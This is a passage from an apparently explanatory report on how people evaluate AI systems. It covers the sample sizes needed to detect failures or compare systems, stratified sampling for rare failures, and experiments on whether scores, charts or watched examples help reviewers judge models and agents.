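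The first study suggests that the pictograph did not simply make surgery look better. Among people who read representative stories, about the same share chose surgery with the pictograph and quiz (38%) as without them (41%). The pictograph and quiz made a difference only when the stories were unrepresentative.

However, in later experiments with more than 4,000 participants, stories about treatments that hadn't worked changed people's beliefs about those treatments even when a pictograph (an icon array) accompanied the stories.

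Experts can also rely too much on stories. Knowledge Problem's *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win* quotes a summary of experiments in which accounting decision makers ignored or underweighted statistics that contradicted an anecdote, even though the statistics were better evidence. Two decision aids, one of which used counterarguments, reduced the bias.

The wider evidence is consistent with this but limited. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that adding anecdotes about harm to a number makes the harm seem more likely. Three findings showed this effect and one did not. They also found only moderate evidence that anecdotes change what people intend to do. The two findings that clearly show this come from the same article, by Betsch and colleagues. A third showed no effect on whether people intended to try recreational drugs, perhaps because they had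 already decided. None of these findings shows that anecdotes change what people do.

People give a lot of weight to the cases in front of them, so experience makes them neglect rare events, while anecdotes make them worry too much about them. For example, a doctor who sees a small random sample of cases may worry too little about seizures, because the sample usually contains none. A story about a seizure can have the opposite effect, because it puts a case in front of the doctor however rare seizures are.

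### Who picked the cases?

Suppose treatment A cures 75% of patients and treatment B cures 50%, but a reader doesn't know which one a clinic uses. The reader meets four of the clinic's patients, all cured. If they were chosen at random, this would happen 32% of the time with A (0.75^4) and 6% of the time with B (0.5^4). Four cures are therefore about five times as likely with A as with B, which makes them useful evidence about the clinic's cure rate.

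Now suppose the clinic chose four cured patients for its brochure. If it has treated hundreds of people, it could easily find four cured by either treatment. The brochure would look the same whichever treatment it used, so the patients' stories give the reader no reason to favour A over B. They mainly show what the clinic wants people to believe. Adding more stories wouldn't help much, since a clinic with 200 cured patients could print 40 stories as easily as four.

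Individual cases can mislead even when nobody selects them dishonestly. Patients with unusually good or bad results may be more likely to write about their treatment online, and a journalist looking for an interesting patient will tend to find an unusual one.

A chosen case can still be good evidence that something is possible. One well-documented death from an operation proves that the operation can kill, and the patient's records may show what went wrong. But one death is very weak evidence of how often patients die. Readers need a count or a random sample to estimate that.

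It also helps to know the rule used to choose the cases. If an auditor ranks all 400 of a surgeon's patients by how well they recovered and shows the four worst, the reader learns that the other 396 recovered at least as well. If those four only had a few extra days in hospital, the surgeon's results are excellent. The reader would learn much less from the same four records in the surgeon's own brochure, or from four web pages that a developer had picked for a demonstration.

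## How many examples must a reviewer see?

The number depends on how rare a failure is or, when comparing two systems, how close their success rates are. A reviewer needs about 300 random examples to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that affects one output in 100, and almost 700 from each system to tell a 90% success rate from an 85% one. Reviewers seldom look at that many. They can find failures with far fewer examples by looking where failures are likely, but then they have to correct for that selection when estimating how common the failures are.

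### The chance of missing a failure

Suppose a web-page generator fails on a share *p* of its pages. One random page is fine with probability 1 − *p*, and two random pages are both fine with probability (1 − *p*)². The chance that *n* random pages are all fine is therefore (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Failure rate | Chance that 20 random examples show no failure | Examples needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
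|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 1 in 400 | 95% | 1,197 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 2,995 |

The last column is always close to 3/*p*. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the chance of missing it, (1 − *p*)^*n*, has to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*.

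The formula assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the kind of requests the generator will get in use. Twenty pages built for the same request may all fail or all succeed, so the reviewer may learn little more from them than from one page. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer notices only half of them, a 1% failure rate is effectively 0.5%, and the reviewer needs about 600 examples instead of 300.

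Adding reviewers helps only if they look at different pages. Ten people who all see the same 20 pages still have an 82% chance of missing a failure that appears on 1% of pages. If each person sees a different 20, the panel covers 200 pages and the chance falls to 13%.

### When no failure turns up

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a sample with no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). If an event has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. A reviewer who has seen 60 good pages and no bad ones can therefore rule out a failure rate much above 5%, but not one of 2% or 3%. The calculation is useful because people who judge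 from experience tend to act as if rare events were rarer than they are.

The upper limit isn't a good estimate of the failure rate, though. Suppose the company's old generator is known to fail on 3% of its pages, and a new one has built 60 pages without a failure. Someone who cautiously uses the upper limit, 5%, as the new generator's failure rate will keep the old one, even though the new one may well be better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that upper limits can backfire like this when people use them in further predictions or decisions.

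They also warn against starting from a supposedly neutral assumption about the rate, because different neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 60 clean pages, one standard choice (a uniform prior) gives an average estimate of 1.6%, and another (the Jeffreys prior) gives 0.8%. They prefer to start from what is already known, such as the failure rates of similar generators, and then consider the whole range of rates that remain plausible.

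### Telling two systems apart

Comparing two systems takes more examples than finding a failure, because both samples vary by chance. Suppose one generator succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 85%, and a reviewer sees 20 random outputs from each. The better generator will have more successes only about 60% of the time. The two will tie about 17% of the time, and the worse one will have more successes about 23% of the time.

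To detect the difference reliably, the usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that a real difference of this size will be statistically significant at the 5% level. The number of examples per system is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term is the variance of the two success rates. The denominator is the square of the difference between the two rates, so halving the difference requires about four times as many examples.

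This calculation assumes that the pages are random and independent, that each one clearly succeeds or fails, and that each generator gets a separate set of requests. The last assumption is easy to improve on by giving both generators the same requests. Suppose that on every 100 requests, both succeed on 82, only the better one succeeds on 8, only the worse one on 3, and both fail on 7. The success rates are still 90% and 85%, but about 340 requests are now enough, because requests on which both succeed or both fail no longer add noise.

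A company choosing between two generators needs less evidence than a researcher who wants to prove a difference. With separate requests, about 240 pages from each would put the better generator ahead roughly 95% of the time. If the two are so close that the worse one often comes out ahead after 240 pages, choosing it may do little harm.

### Votes between two outputs

Reviewers often see two outputs side by side and say which they prefer. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined how many such votes a comparison needs. The number depends mainly on the preference margin, δ, which is the gap between the better system's true share of votes and 50%. A 90% chance of detecting a preference at the 5% significance level takes about 2.63/δ² votes.

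If reviewers prefer one system 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the test needs about 730 votes. In the earlier example, matching the pages by request raised generator E's share of wins over F from 56% to 67%. At 67%, about 90 votes would be enough.

These figures leave out ties, which are most common when systems are close. Among the close pairs in one of Lee's datasets, the median tie rate was 21%, so 730 usable votes would take about 925 comparisons.

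Lee applied the formula to four collections of human votes. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter their own requests and compare two chatbots' answers, while MT-Bench uses a fixed set of questions. Pick-a-Pic contains votes on images, and BigCodeArena contains votes on programs that people could run.

| Data | Comparisons examined | Votes per comparison | Preference between 40% and 60% |
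|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 pairs of models | at least 200 | 18% |
| MT-Bench | 15 pairs of models | varied | 20% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 combinations of a request and two models | at least 10 | 14% |
| BigCodeArena | 66 pairs of models | at least 10 | 41% |

The close comparisons typically need hundreds or thousands of votes. But the table doesn't support the claim in Lee's abstract that most comparisons have small margins. In Chatbot Arena, the median margin was 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. Lee points out that pairs with a clear winner may have attracted more votes and so been more likely to qualify for the analysis. The last two rows are also uncertain, because ten votes give only a rough estimate of a margin. If 70% of people preferred one system, ten votes would still split 4–6, 5–5 or 6–4 about a third of the time.

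Allocating votes strategically doesn't help much either. Lee proves that when the preference is spread evenly over many kinds of request, no strategy does substantially better than giving each kind its natural share of votes. When the difference lies in a few kinds, a reviewer can collect some votes on every kind, then focus on those with the largest gaps. In a replay of the MT-Bench votes, this raised the average chance of detecting a difference only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

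When a test with 100 votes finds no significant preference, that is weak evidence that the two systems are equally good. Such a test would detect a true 56% preference only about one time in five, and even an exact 50–50 split leaves a confidence interval from about 40% to 60%. To show that two systems are nearly equal, a company should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough votes for the confidence interval to rule out a difference that large.

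### Fewer than 100 examples

Many reviews will never reach these numbers, because a transcript, the full record of an AI agent's attempt at a task, can take far longer to read than a web page takes to view. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to find which statistical methods remain reliable with fewer than 100 items, and built the results into evalstats, a free Python package.

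For a single success rate, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, a confidence interval that still works well near 0% and 100%. If 18 of 20 pages succeed, it runs from 70% to 97%. To compare systems, Arawjo advises researchers to test them on the same items and report an interval for the difference in success rates, instead of judging by eye whether two separate intervals overlap. For that difference, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price that is related to the Wilson interval.

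Bootstrap intervals call for caution. Researchers make them by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data they already have, and in Arawjo's simulations they were too narrow nearly everywhere. The reason is clearest in the extreme case where all 20 pages succeed. Every new sample then also contains 20 successes, so a simple bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

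evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15 examples. Arawjo chose that cutoff partly for convenience, so it doesn't mean that 15 examples are enough for a decision. An interval from 15 examples correctly reflects the uncertainty, but it is still very wide.

An AI judge (a language model that scores outputs) can make a small set of human scores more informative. The judge scores everything, and people score a random subset. The researcher can use the gap between the two sets of scores on that subset to estimate the judge's bias and correct the overall result. Arawjo finds that when the judge's scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with human scores, each human score is as informative as about one and a half human scores without the judge. Testing the judge's uncorrected scores is much riskier. In the simulations with five-point ratings, false findings were most common when the judge's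 agreement with people was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers usually consider excellent.

### How many outputs people inspect

*Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (Assogba, Pearce and Elliott, 2023) reports interviews with four people who trained and evaluated image generators at a large technology company. The interviews predate most of today's image generators. The models often produced hundreds of thousands of images, but one person looked at about 64 per evaluation step and never more than 100. Another reviewed at least 200 alone but about 50 with a team, because it was hard for a group to agree on more than 50 at a time.

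Newer figures are similar. For *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2025) interviewed five people who audit generative AI. The auditors most often reviewed about ten images at once, though some had reviewed hundreds. One had generated around 30 images for each of ten occupations to see how the model depicted people such as janitors and chief executives.

Academic researchers usually report how many outputs people judged but rarely calculate in advance how many they need. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in conference papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged long AI-generated texts.

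Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, found that 12 of 19 practitioners building products on language models began with informal "vibe checks", trying the system and relying on their impressions. One made sensible use of these few examples by using them to decide what to look for, then generating a larger, more structured set of responses for users to rate.

Some faults, such as a model repeating the same image, are visible only when a reviewer sees examples together, so showing more of them one by one doesn't help. Using a viewing tool called Ravel, Assogba and colleagues found 100 images from one model that looked virtually identical, although half should have shown a typewriter keyboard and half a space bar.

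### Looking where failures are likely

The tool Ravel grouped similar images and ranked the groups by automatic scores. In a demonstration with 60,000 computer-generated faces, the ten groups that scored worst for realism all contained images with obvious defects. The user could see that the model had trouble with face paint and with hands in front of faces. Assogba and colleagues ran the demonstration themselves, so it shows what the tool can do but doesn't measure how much it helps a typical reviewer.

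In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) gave 16 AI researchers and practitioners ten minutes to look for problems in a model's explanations of its answers about images. With a plain sortable table, participants opened 5.6 examples on average and flagged 1.7. With charts that let them filter by several scores at once, they opened 6.3 and flagged 2.4. The difference in flagged examples was only just significant (p = 0.04), and nobody checked whether the flagged problems were real. Some flags were complaints about the automatic scores rather than the explanations.

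Reviewers can need far fewer examples if they look where failures are concentrated. Suppose a generator has built 10,000 pages, of which 1,000 contain a form. Of the pages with forms, 91 are broken, compared with 9 of the other 9,000. The overall failure rate is 1%, so a reviewer who picks pages at random needs 299 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only 32 if they pick from the pages with forms.

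But about 9% of the pages in that second sample will be broken, nine times the true rate. The reviewer can correct this by sampling both groups and weighting the results, a method called stratified sampling:

1. The reviewer picks 100 pages with forms and 100 without, at random within each group.
2. Suppose 9 of the first 100 are broken and none of the second. The raw failure rate is 9 in 200, or 4.5%, which is far too high.
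3. Pages with forms make up 10% of the total, so the corrected estimate is 0.1 × 9% + 0.9 × 0%, or 0.9%.

In this example, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 600 randomly chosen pages. The gain depends on guessing correctly where the failures are. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the ideal sample would consist of the failures themselves, which nobody can identify before checking. Its method combines groups with weights inside each group, which makes the estimate less vulnerable to a poor guess.

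Such methods matter most for very rare failures. A system that works 99.999% of the time fails about once in 100,000 outputs, and a random search would need about 300,000 examples to be fairly sure of finding one failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts the sample towards kinds of input that have produced failures, then weights the results to recover the true rate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do something similar while a language model is still writing, by sampling more from unfinished answers that seem likely to go wrong. They found this more efficient and reliable than sampling at random.

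The weights work only if the reviewer knows how likely each output was to be chosen, and if every kind of output that might fail could have been chosen. A reviewer who browses until something looks wrong has no such probabilities, so no weighting can turn those finds into a failure rate. Even a properly weighted estimate can depend heavily on a single output. In the example above, each sampled page without a form counts as 90 pages. If one of those 100 pages had been broken, the estimated failure rate would have doubled from 0.9% to 1.8%.

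## Do people judge an AI system better from its scores or from watching it?

Experiments haven't settled this, because researchers have rarely shown one group a system's scores and another group its behaviour. In the closest test, people worked out what game-playing agents valued more accurately from charts than from videos, but the charts contained information the videos lacked. Other experiments suggest that telling people a system's accuracy can raise their trust in it even when the figure is very poor, and that what people learn from watching a system depends heavily on which moments they see.

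### Charts and videos of game-playing agents

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues asked people to judge what software agents valued in two games. In one, the agent drove a car on a four-lane highway and earned points for speeding up, changing lanes or keeping to the rightmost lane. The researchers trained four agents with different rewards. One, called Fast and Furious, got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. In the other game, Pacman, three agents differed in how much they valued normal pills, power pills and blue ghosts, which Pacman can eat for a short time after eating a power pill.

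Participants looked at two goals at a time, such as speed and being in the right lane, and said which one the agent gave more weight to, or whether it weighted both equally. They didn't rate how well the agents played.

Some participants watched videos. A method called HIGHLIGHTS chose the clips as follows:

1. The trained agent plays many games (2,000 on the highway and 1,000 in Pacman) while the software records them.
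2. At every moment, the agent has an estimate of the future reward that each possible action would bring. The software uses these estimates to measure how much the choice matters. On the highway, it subtracts the estimate for the worst action from the estimate for the best. In Pacman, where some actions are redundant, it subtracts the second best from the best.
3. The software picks the moments with the largest gaps, eight for the highway and five for Pacman, and shows each one in a short clip with the ten steps before and after it. In Pacman, it also avoids moments that look alike.

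A comparison group watched clips of moments chosen at random.

Other participants saw bar charts of the agent's reward estimates instead of videos. An ordinary agent learns a single estimate of future reward for each action. These agents learned a separate estimate for each type of reward, added them up and took the action with the highest total. Suppose the estimates for changing lanes are 9 points for lane changes, 5 for speed and 1 for being in the right lane, while those for staying put are 4, 6 and 2. The agent changes lanes because 15 is more than 12. The chart has three bars for each action, so a reader can see that the agent changed lanes because of the points for lane changes. In Pacman, the chart showed only the action the agent took.

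Each chart came with a still image of the moment it described, so nobody saw a chart without an example. Half of the people with charts saw moments that HIGHLIGHTS had picked, and the other half saw random moments. The group that got both displays therefore saw important moments as stills, not as videos.

After exclusions, the highway experiment had 127 participants and the Pacman experiment had 159. Those with charts judged the agents' priorities significantly better in both games. The test statistics imply that a random person with charts would outscore a random person with videos roughly two times in three on the highway and three times in four in Pacman. People did better with videos of important moments than with videos of random moments in Pacman (p = 0.002), but not on the highway. Charts of important moments weren't significantly better than charts of random ones in either game.

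Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination did help when an agent valued two things almost equally. The table shows how often people answered correctly in the two cases the paper gives.

| Display | Fast and Furious: speed over lane changes | Blue Ghost agent: ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Videos of important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Charts with stills of random moments | 44% | 20% |
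| Charts with stills of important moments | 55% | 31% |

This is weak evidence. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. In Pacman, no group did better than that. On the highway, the combination beat guessing, but its 95% confidence interval (41% to 69%) overlaps the interval for charts of random moments (34% to 54%).

The low scores for videos are easier to explain. A car that gets 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes will do plenty of both, so its driving is poor evidence of which action earns more points. The chart shows this almost directly.

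That is also why this experiment doesn't show that charts are better than examples in general. Its charts displayed the agent's own estimates, which nobody could have read off a video, while most charts restate numbers that the reader could get from a table. The questions also asked about what the bars measured, and in Pacman the researchers had used the same estimates to help decide the right answers. They acknowledge that the charts may have suited the task too well. Someone who wanted to know whether the car drives safely might learn more by watching it.

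Not every added display helps. In an earlier experiment by Huber and colleagues, people who watched an agent also saw which parts of the screen had influenced it, but the extra information did little for their understanding. Septon and colleagues suggest that these displays show what an agent attends to, but that people must still work out how that affects its decisions.

Participants' ratings didn't reflect how much the charts had helped. In the highway task, confidence and satisfaction were about the same with every display. In Pacman, ratings averaged 4.93 out of 7 for videos of random moments and 5.34 to 5.39 for the other three displays, so people who watched the important moments were about as satisfied as people with charts, although they got fewer answers right.

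### Which moments people watch

People who watch an agent also have to work out what it would do in situations they haven't seen. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, asked 147 people to predict an agent's actions after seeing a selection of its earlier actions. In one task, the agent chose between four drug treatments based on six blood measurements. In the other, it moved around a grid of coloured tiles.

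People predicted between 33% and 45% of the treatments correctly, depending on which examples they saw, and about 38% of the moves on the grid. Guessing would have got 25% of the treatments and 20% of the moves right. Software that made predictions from the same examples did much better (67% to 78% for the treatments) when the examples suited its way of generalising, so the examples contained more information than people used.

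The participants' explanations suggest that they generalised in two ways. Some copied the most similar example, while others tried to work out the agent's goal. With the treatments, 78% described the first approach and only one person described the second. On the grid, the 20 people who described looking for a goal got 66% of the moves right, compared with 27% for the 11 who matched similar examples. Two reviewers can therefore learn very different things from the same sample.

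Reviewers often have to decide whether a new version of a system is better than the old one, which is harder than predicting what one system will do. People can be poor at noticing changes between versions. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) found that people who corrected an image detection system trusted it less than people who only watched it. It found no significant effect on trust from whether the system's accuracy had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

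Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether better-chosen examples would help. Their 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then proposed replacing the agent with whichever of several ready-made agents best matched the corrections. The replacement was often better, but sometimes worse. In each of five rounds, most participants watched the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched the agents on the board where the participants had made their corrections, one on a random board, and one on a board where the two agents' scores differed most. A control group wasn't shown a demonstration or given a choice.

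The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen agent had the higher average score over 18 boards. When the new agent was worse, people who saw the board with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the board they had corrected. When the new agent was better, the two groups did about equally well.

People who saw the corrected board learned only about that board. When the new agent was better there, they recognised it 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the biggest difference. Similarly, if a reviewer reports a broken menu and then sees the same page with a working one, the fix may be real, but the reviewer learns little about the system's other pages.

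Again, people's satisfaction ratings didn't show which display worked. They averaged 4.98 for the corrected board, 4.90 for the biggest difference and 4.61 for a random board, and the differences weren't significant.

The significance tests seem to count every choice separately, although each participant made up to five, so the p-values somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence. A bigger limitation is that no group saw the scores. The software had to run and score both agents to find the board where they differed most. It could have printed their average scores over the 18 boards, which would have answered the question. So the experiment supports the older idea behind HIGHLIGHTS, that well-chosen examples are more useful than arbitrary ones, but it can't show whether any examples are more useful than a score.

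### Stated and observed accuracy

People who use an AI system often know both the accuracy its developer reports and how well it has done so far. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied both. Participants read about people who had been on speed dates, and predicted whether each person would want to see their date again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

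The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases, and others got no figure. This involved no deception, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies and picked 40 dates on which all four gave the same answers. After 20 dates, participants saw a feedback screen showing that the model had been right 80% of the time and how often they had been right themselves.

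Before the feedback, people were more likely to switch to the model's answer if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than if it was 60% or 70%. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched. After the feedback, it still had an effect but accounted for only 1.4% of the variation.

A second experiment, with 757 people, used easier and harder sets of dates. When the feedback screen showed an observed accuracy of 55%, the stated accuracy (60% or 90%) no longer made a detectable difference, but it still mattered when the observed accuracy was 100%. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, observed accuracy affected trust whatever the stated accuracy was. Stated accuracy also had an effect at every level of observed accuracy, probably because the researchers had widened the gap between the stated figures to 50% and 90%.

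Much of this is reasonable. A model that is 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer right in only about one of every 17,000 sets of 20, so people who saw 55% had good reason to ignore the stated figure. But the stated figure is still useful when people see 16 out of 20, because that result is compatible with either 90% or 60% accuracy. A 90% model would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, and a 60% model would get 16 or more right about 5% of the time. It's harder to justify holding a stated 60% against a model that has just got 20 out of 20, although people may have thought those dates were unusually easy.

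In these experiments, however, the "observed" accuracy was just a second number on a screen, and participants never found out whether the model was right about any particular date. They were weighing a score from a large test against a score from 20 recent cases, so the experiments don't compare seeing a score with watching the model. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, later added a third number, the model's confidence in each prediction.

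### Can people tell how accurate a system is?

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing what people learn from a system's answers. Participants classified 18 pictures of faces as real or synthetic on their own, then another 18 with an AI's verdict above each picture. Some groups got no information about the AI's accuracy. Four groups of 50 saw a statement that the AI was right 60% or 90% of the time. The statement was true for two of these groups and false for the other two.

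| AI's actual accuracy | Stated accuracy | People agreed with the AI | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 56% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 60% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 61% |
| 90% | none | 63% | 63% |
| 90% | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| 90% | 90% | 65% | 65% |

Stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised agreement by only three or four points. With 50 people in each group and wide variation between them, neither difference is statistically significant on its own. The AI's actual accuracy seemed to matter more, and Boyd and colleagues conclude that people can sense how good an AI is from its verdicts alone.

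But people can agree with an AI without trusting it. Without help, people were right about 56% of the time. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the AI would still agree with a 90% accurate AI about 55% of the time, because both would often be right. The same person would agree with a 10% accurate AI, which the researchers also tested, about 45% of the time. When people weren't told how accurate the AIs were, they agreed with the 90% accurate one 63% of the time and the 10% accurate one 48% of the time. So about ten points of that fifteen-point gap would have appeared even if nobody had noticed that one AI was much better than the other.

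The accurate AI also helped people much less than it could have. People who were told, correctly, that it was right 90% of the time judged 65% of the faces correctly. They could have got about 90% right by copying its verdicts.

People can probably recognise very large differences in accuracy by watching AI systems. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), trust closely followed accuracy, but the classifiers' accuracies were far apart, at 0.03, 0.76 and 0.97. People also need to notice a system's mistakes to judge its accuracy this way. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes earlier research in which non-experts often accepted incorrect labels as valid, and so overestimated a system's accuracy.

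### When any number raises trust

Stating a model's accuracy can also affect people in a way that has little to do with how high the figure is. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the reviews were fake, and people working alone got 51.1% right, about the same as chance. People who saw the verdicts of a model that was 87% accurate got 61.9% right when they weren't told its accuracy and 74.6% right when they were.

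The researchers then gave other groups false figures of 70%, 60% and 50%. People followed the model slightly less often as the figure fell. But even people told it was 50% accurate followed it more often than those given no figure. A model with 50% accuracy is worthless on this task, so they should have ignored it.

When people were also told that 50% accuracy means being correct "5 out of 10 times", they followed the model about 10% less than with the percentage alone, and no more than people who were given no figure. Perhaps many people take a percentage as a sign that someone has tested the system, and think about what it means only when they see it as a count.

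This effect may not be reliable. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which used the same kind of task, an accuracy statement and written guidelines didn't significantly increase trust. But in *Misplaced Trust* (2020), Suresh, Lao and Liccardi gave 175 adults four kinds of information about a system, and all four increased their trust in its recommendations. Lai and Tan also found that highlighting random words in a review increased trust in the model's verdict.

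*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made an AI system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but didn't necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions with it.

### What a few answers suggest about other tasks

An accuracy figure covers only the tasks in the test. Someone who tries a chatbot on a few questions also has to guess how it would do on others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and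 logic puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a sitcom question answered correctly, for instance, isn't likely to affect what they expect in arithmetic. The researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model to predict when they would. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A wrong answer to an easy question seemed especially damaging, while a right answer to an easy question gave little indication of how the system would do on a hard one.

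These are sensible ways to judge a person. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always do arithmetic, so a teacher can learn a lot from a few well-chosen questions. A language model's abilities may not be related in this way. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out how much extra income people would spend in an economics problem but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one question but not in another with nearly the same wording. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

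As a result, a more capable system can be right less often on the work people give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user might correctly give the first model only arithmetic. After seeing the second model solve a hard problem, the same user might assume it can do all three kinds of question and give it equal numbers of each, so a third of its answers would be wrong.

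The evidence that this happened with real models is weaker than the argument. The researchers scored eight models by how well people's predicted expectations matched what each model could do. When trusting a wrong answer and doubting a right one counted equally, GPT-4 did best (0.569, compared with 0.466 for Alpaca, a much smaller model). When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 narrowly did worst (0.379 against 0.392). With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about questions the model gets wrong. That confidence would average just over 60% for both models, and would be one or two points higher for GPT-4. The comparison also used a computer model of people's expectations, and assumed that they had seen just one answer.

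GPT-4 and Llama-2 are several generations old, and people's expectations of AI systems may have changed since. But the problem will remain as long as a system's strengths don't go together the way a person's do. A web-page generator that builds an elaborate animation may still produce a contact form that sends nothing, and a reviewer impressed by the animation may not think to test the form.

### Charts of AI performance

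A single accuracy figure may also not show which mistakes a system makes. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 web pages, of which 100 are broken. It flags 80 of the broken pages and 90 of the 900 working ones.

| | AI flags the page | AI passes the page |
|---|---|---|
| Broken pages | 80 | 20 |
| Sound pages | 90 | 810 |

Researchers call this table a confusion matrix. The AI is right about 890 pages, so its accuracy is 89%. A checker that passed every page would be 90% accurate but useless. The AI catches 80% of the broken pages (its recall), but only 80 of the 170 pages it flags, or 47%, are broken (its precision). In a survey by Kay and colleagues, cited by Yin and colleagues, people tended to give recall more weight than precision when they judged whether a classifier was good enough, though this varied with the application.

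Lay people find these tables difficult. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 7 people and surveyed 102 about their problems with confusion matrices, then designed four alternatives. People liked a flow chart best, followed by a bar chart. A flow chart of the checker could start with 1,000 pages, divide them into 100 broken and 900 sound, and then divide each group into flagged and passed. This shows the denominators, which should make it harder to confuse recall with precision. But the result only shows which display people preferred, and people don't reliably prefer the one they understand best.

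Charts that compare AI systems on benchmarks, or standard tests, can also mislead people. A developer may start the axis at 80%, which makes a two-point lead look enormous, or draw bars whose heights don't match the numbers printed on them. Researchers don't seem to have tested how such charts affect people's judgement of AI systems. The nearest evidence is Okan and colleagues' experiment with misleading medical graphs, which people misread more often than not. Reviewers of AI systems would probably make similar mistakes, since the difficulty is in reading the graph, whatever its subject. Copying the printed figures into a table would avoid most of these mistakes.

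Systems with several agents need a different kind of chart, because one agent's behaviour may make sense only alongside the others'. Suppose two robots can each go left or right. In 100 runs, both go left 40 times, both go right 30 times, and the first goes right while the second goes left 30 times. Both going left is the most common outcome. But separate charts for each robot would show that the first usually goes right (60 runs) and the second usually goes left (70 runs), so a reader might expect that combination to be the most common.

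*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) compared two summaries of robot teams' behaviour. One showed a separate flow chart for each robot. The other listed which robots did which tasks, which tasks had to come first, and the team's three most common plans and how likely each one was. The 20 participants used both summaries. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the team summary and 3.1 with the separate charts.

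They rated the team summary slightly more complete, but no better on six other measures, including understanding and trust, even though they had just learned how many questions they got right with each. The researchers suggest people may have liked the familiar look of the flow charts.

In the same paper's second experiment, 21 people read ready-made answers to questions such as when two robots would do a task, and then predicted what the robots would do. The new method's answers also included other tasks that might have to come first, while the older method's answers listed only definite requirements. People predicted more accurately with the new answers, and this time they rated those answers higher on all seven measures.

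## What happens when reviewers get a score together with each output?

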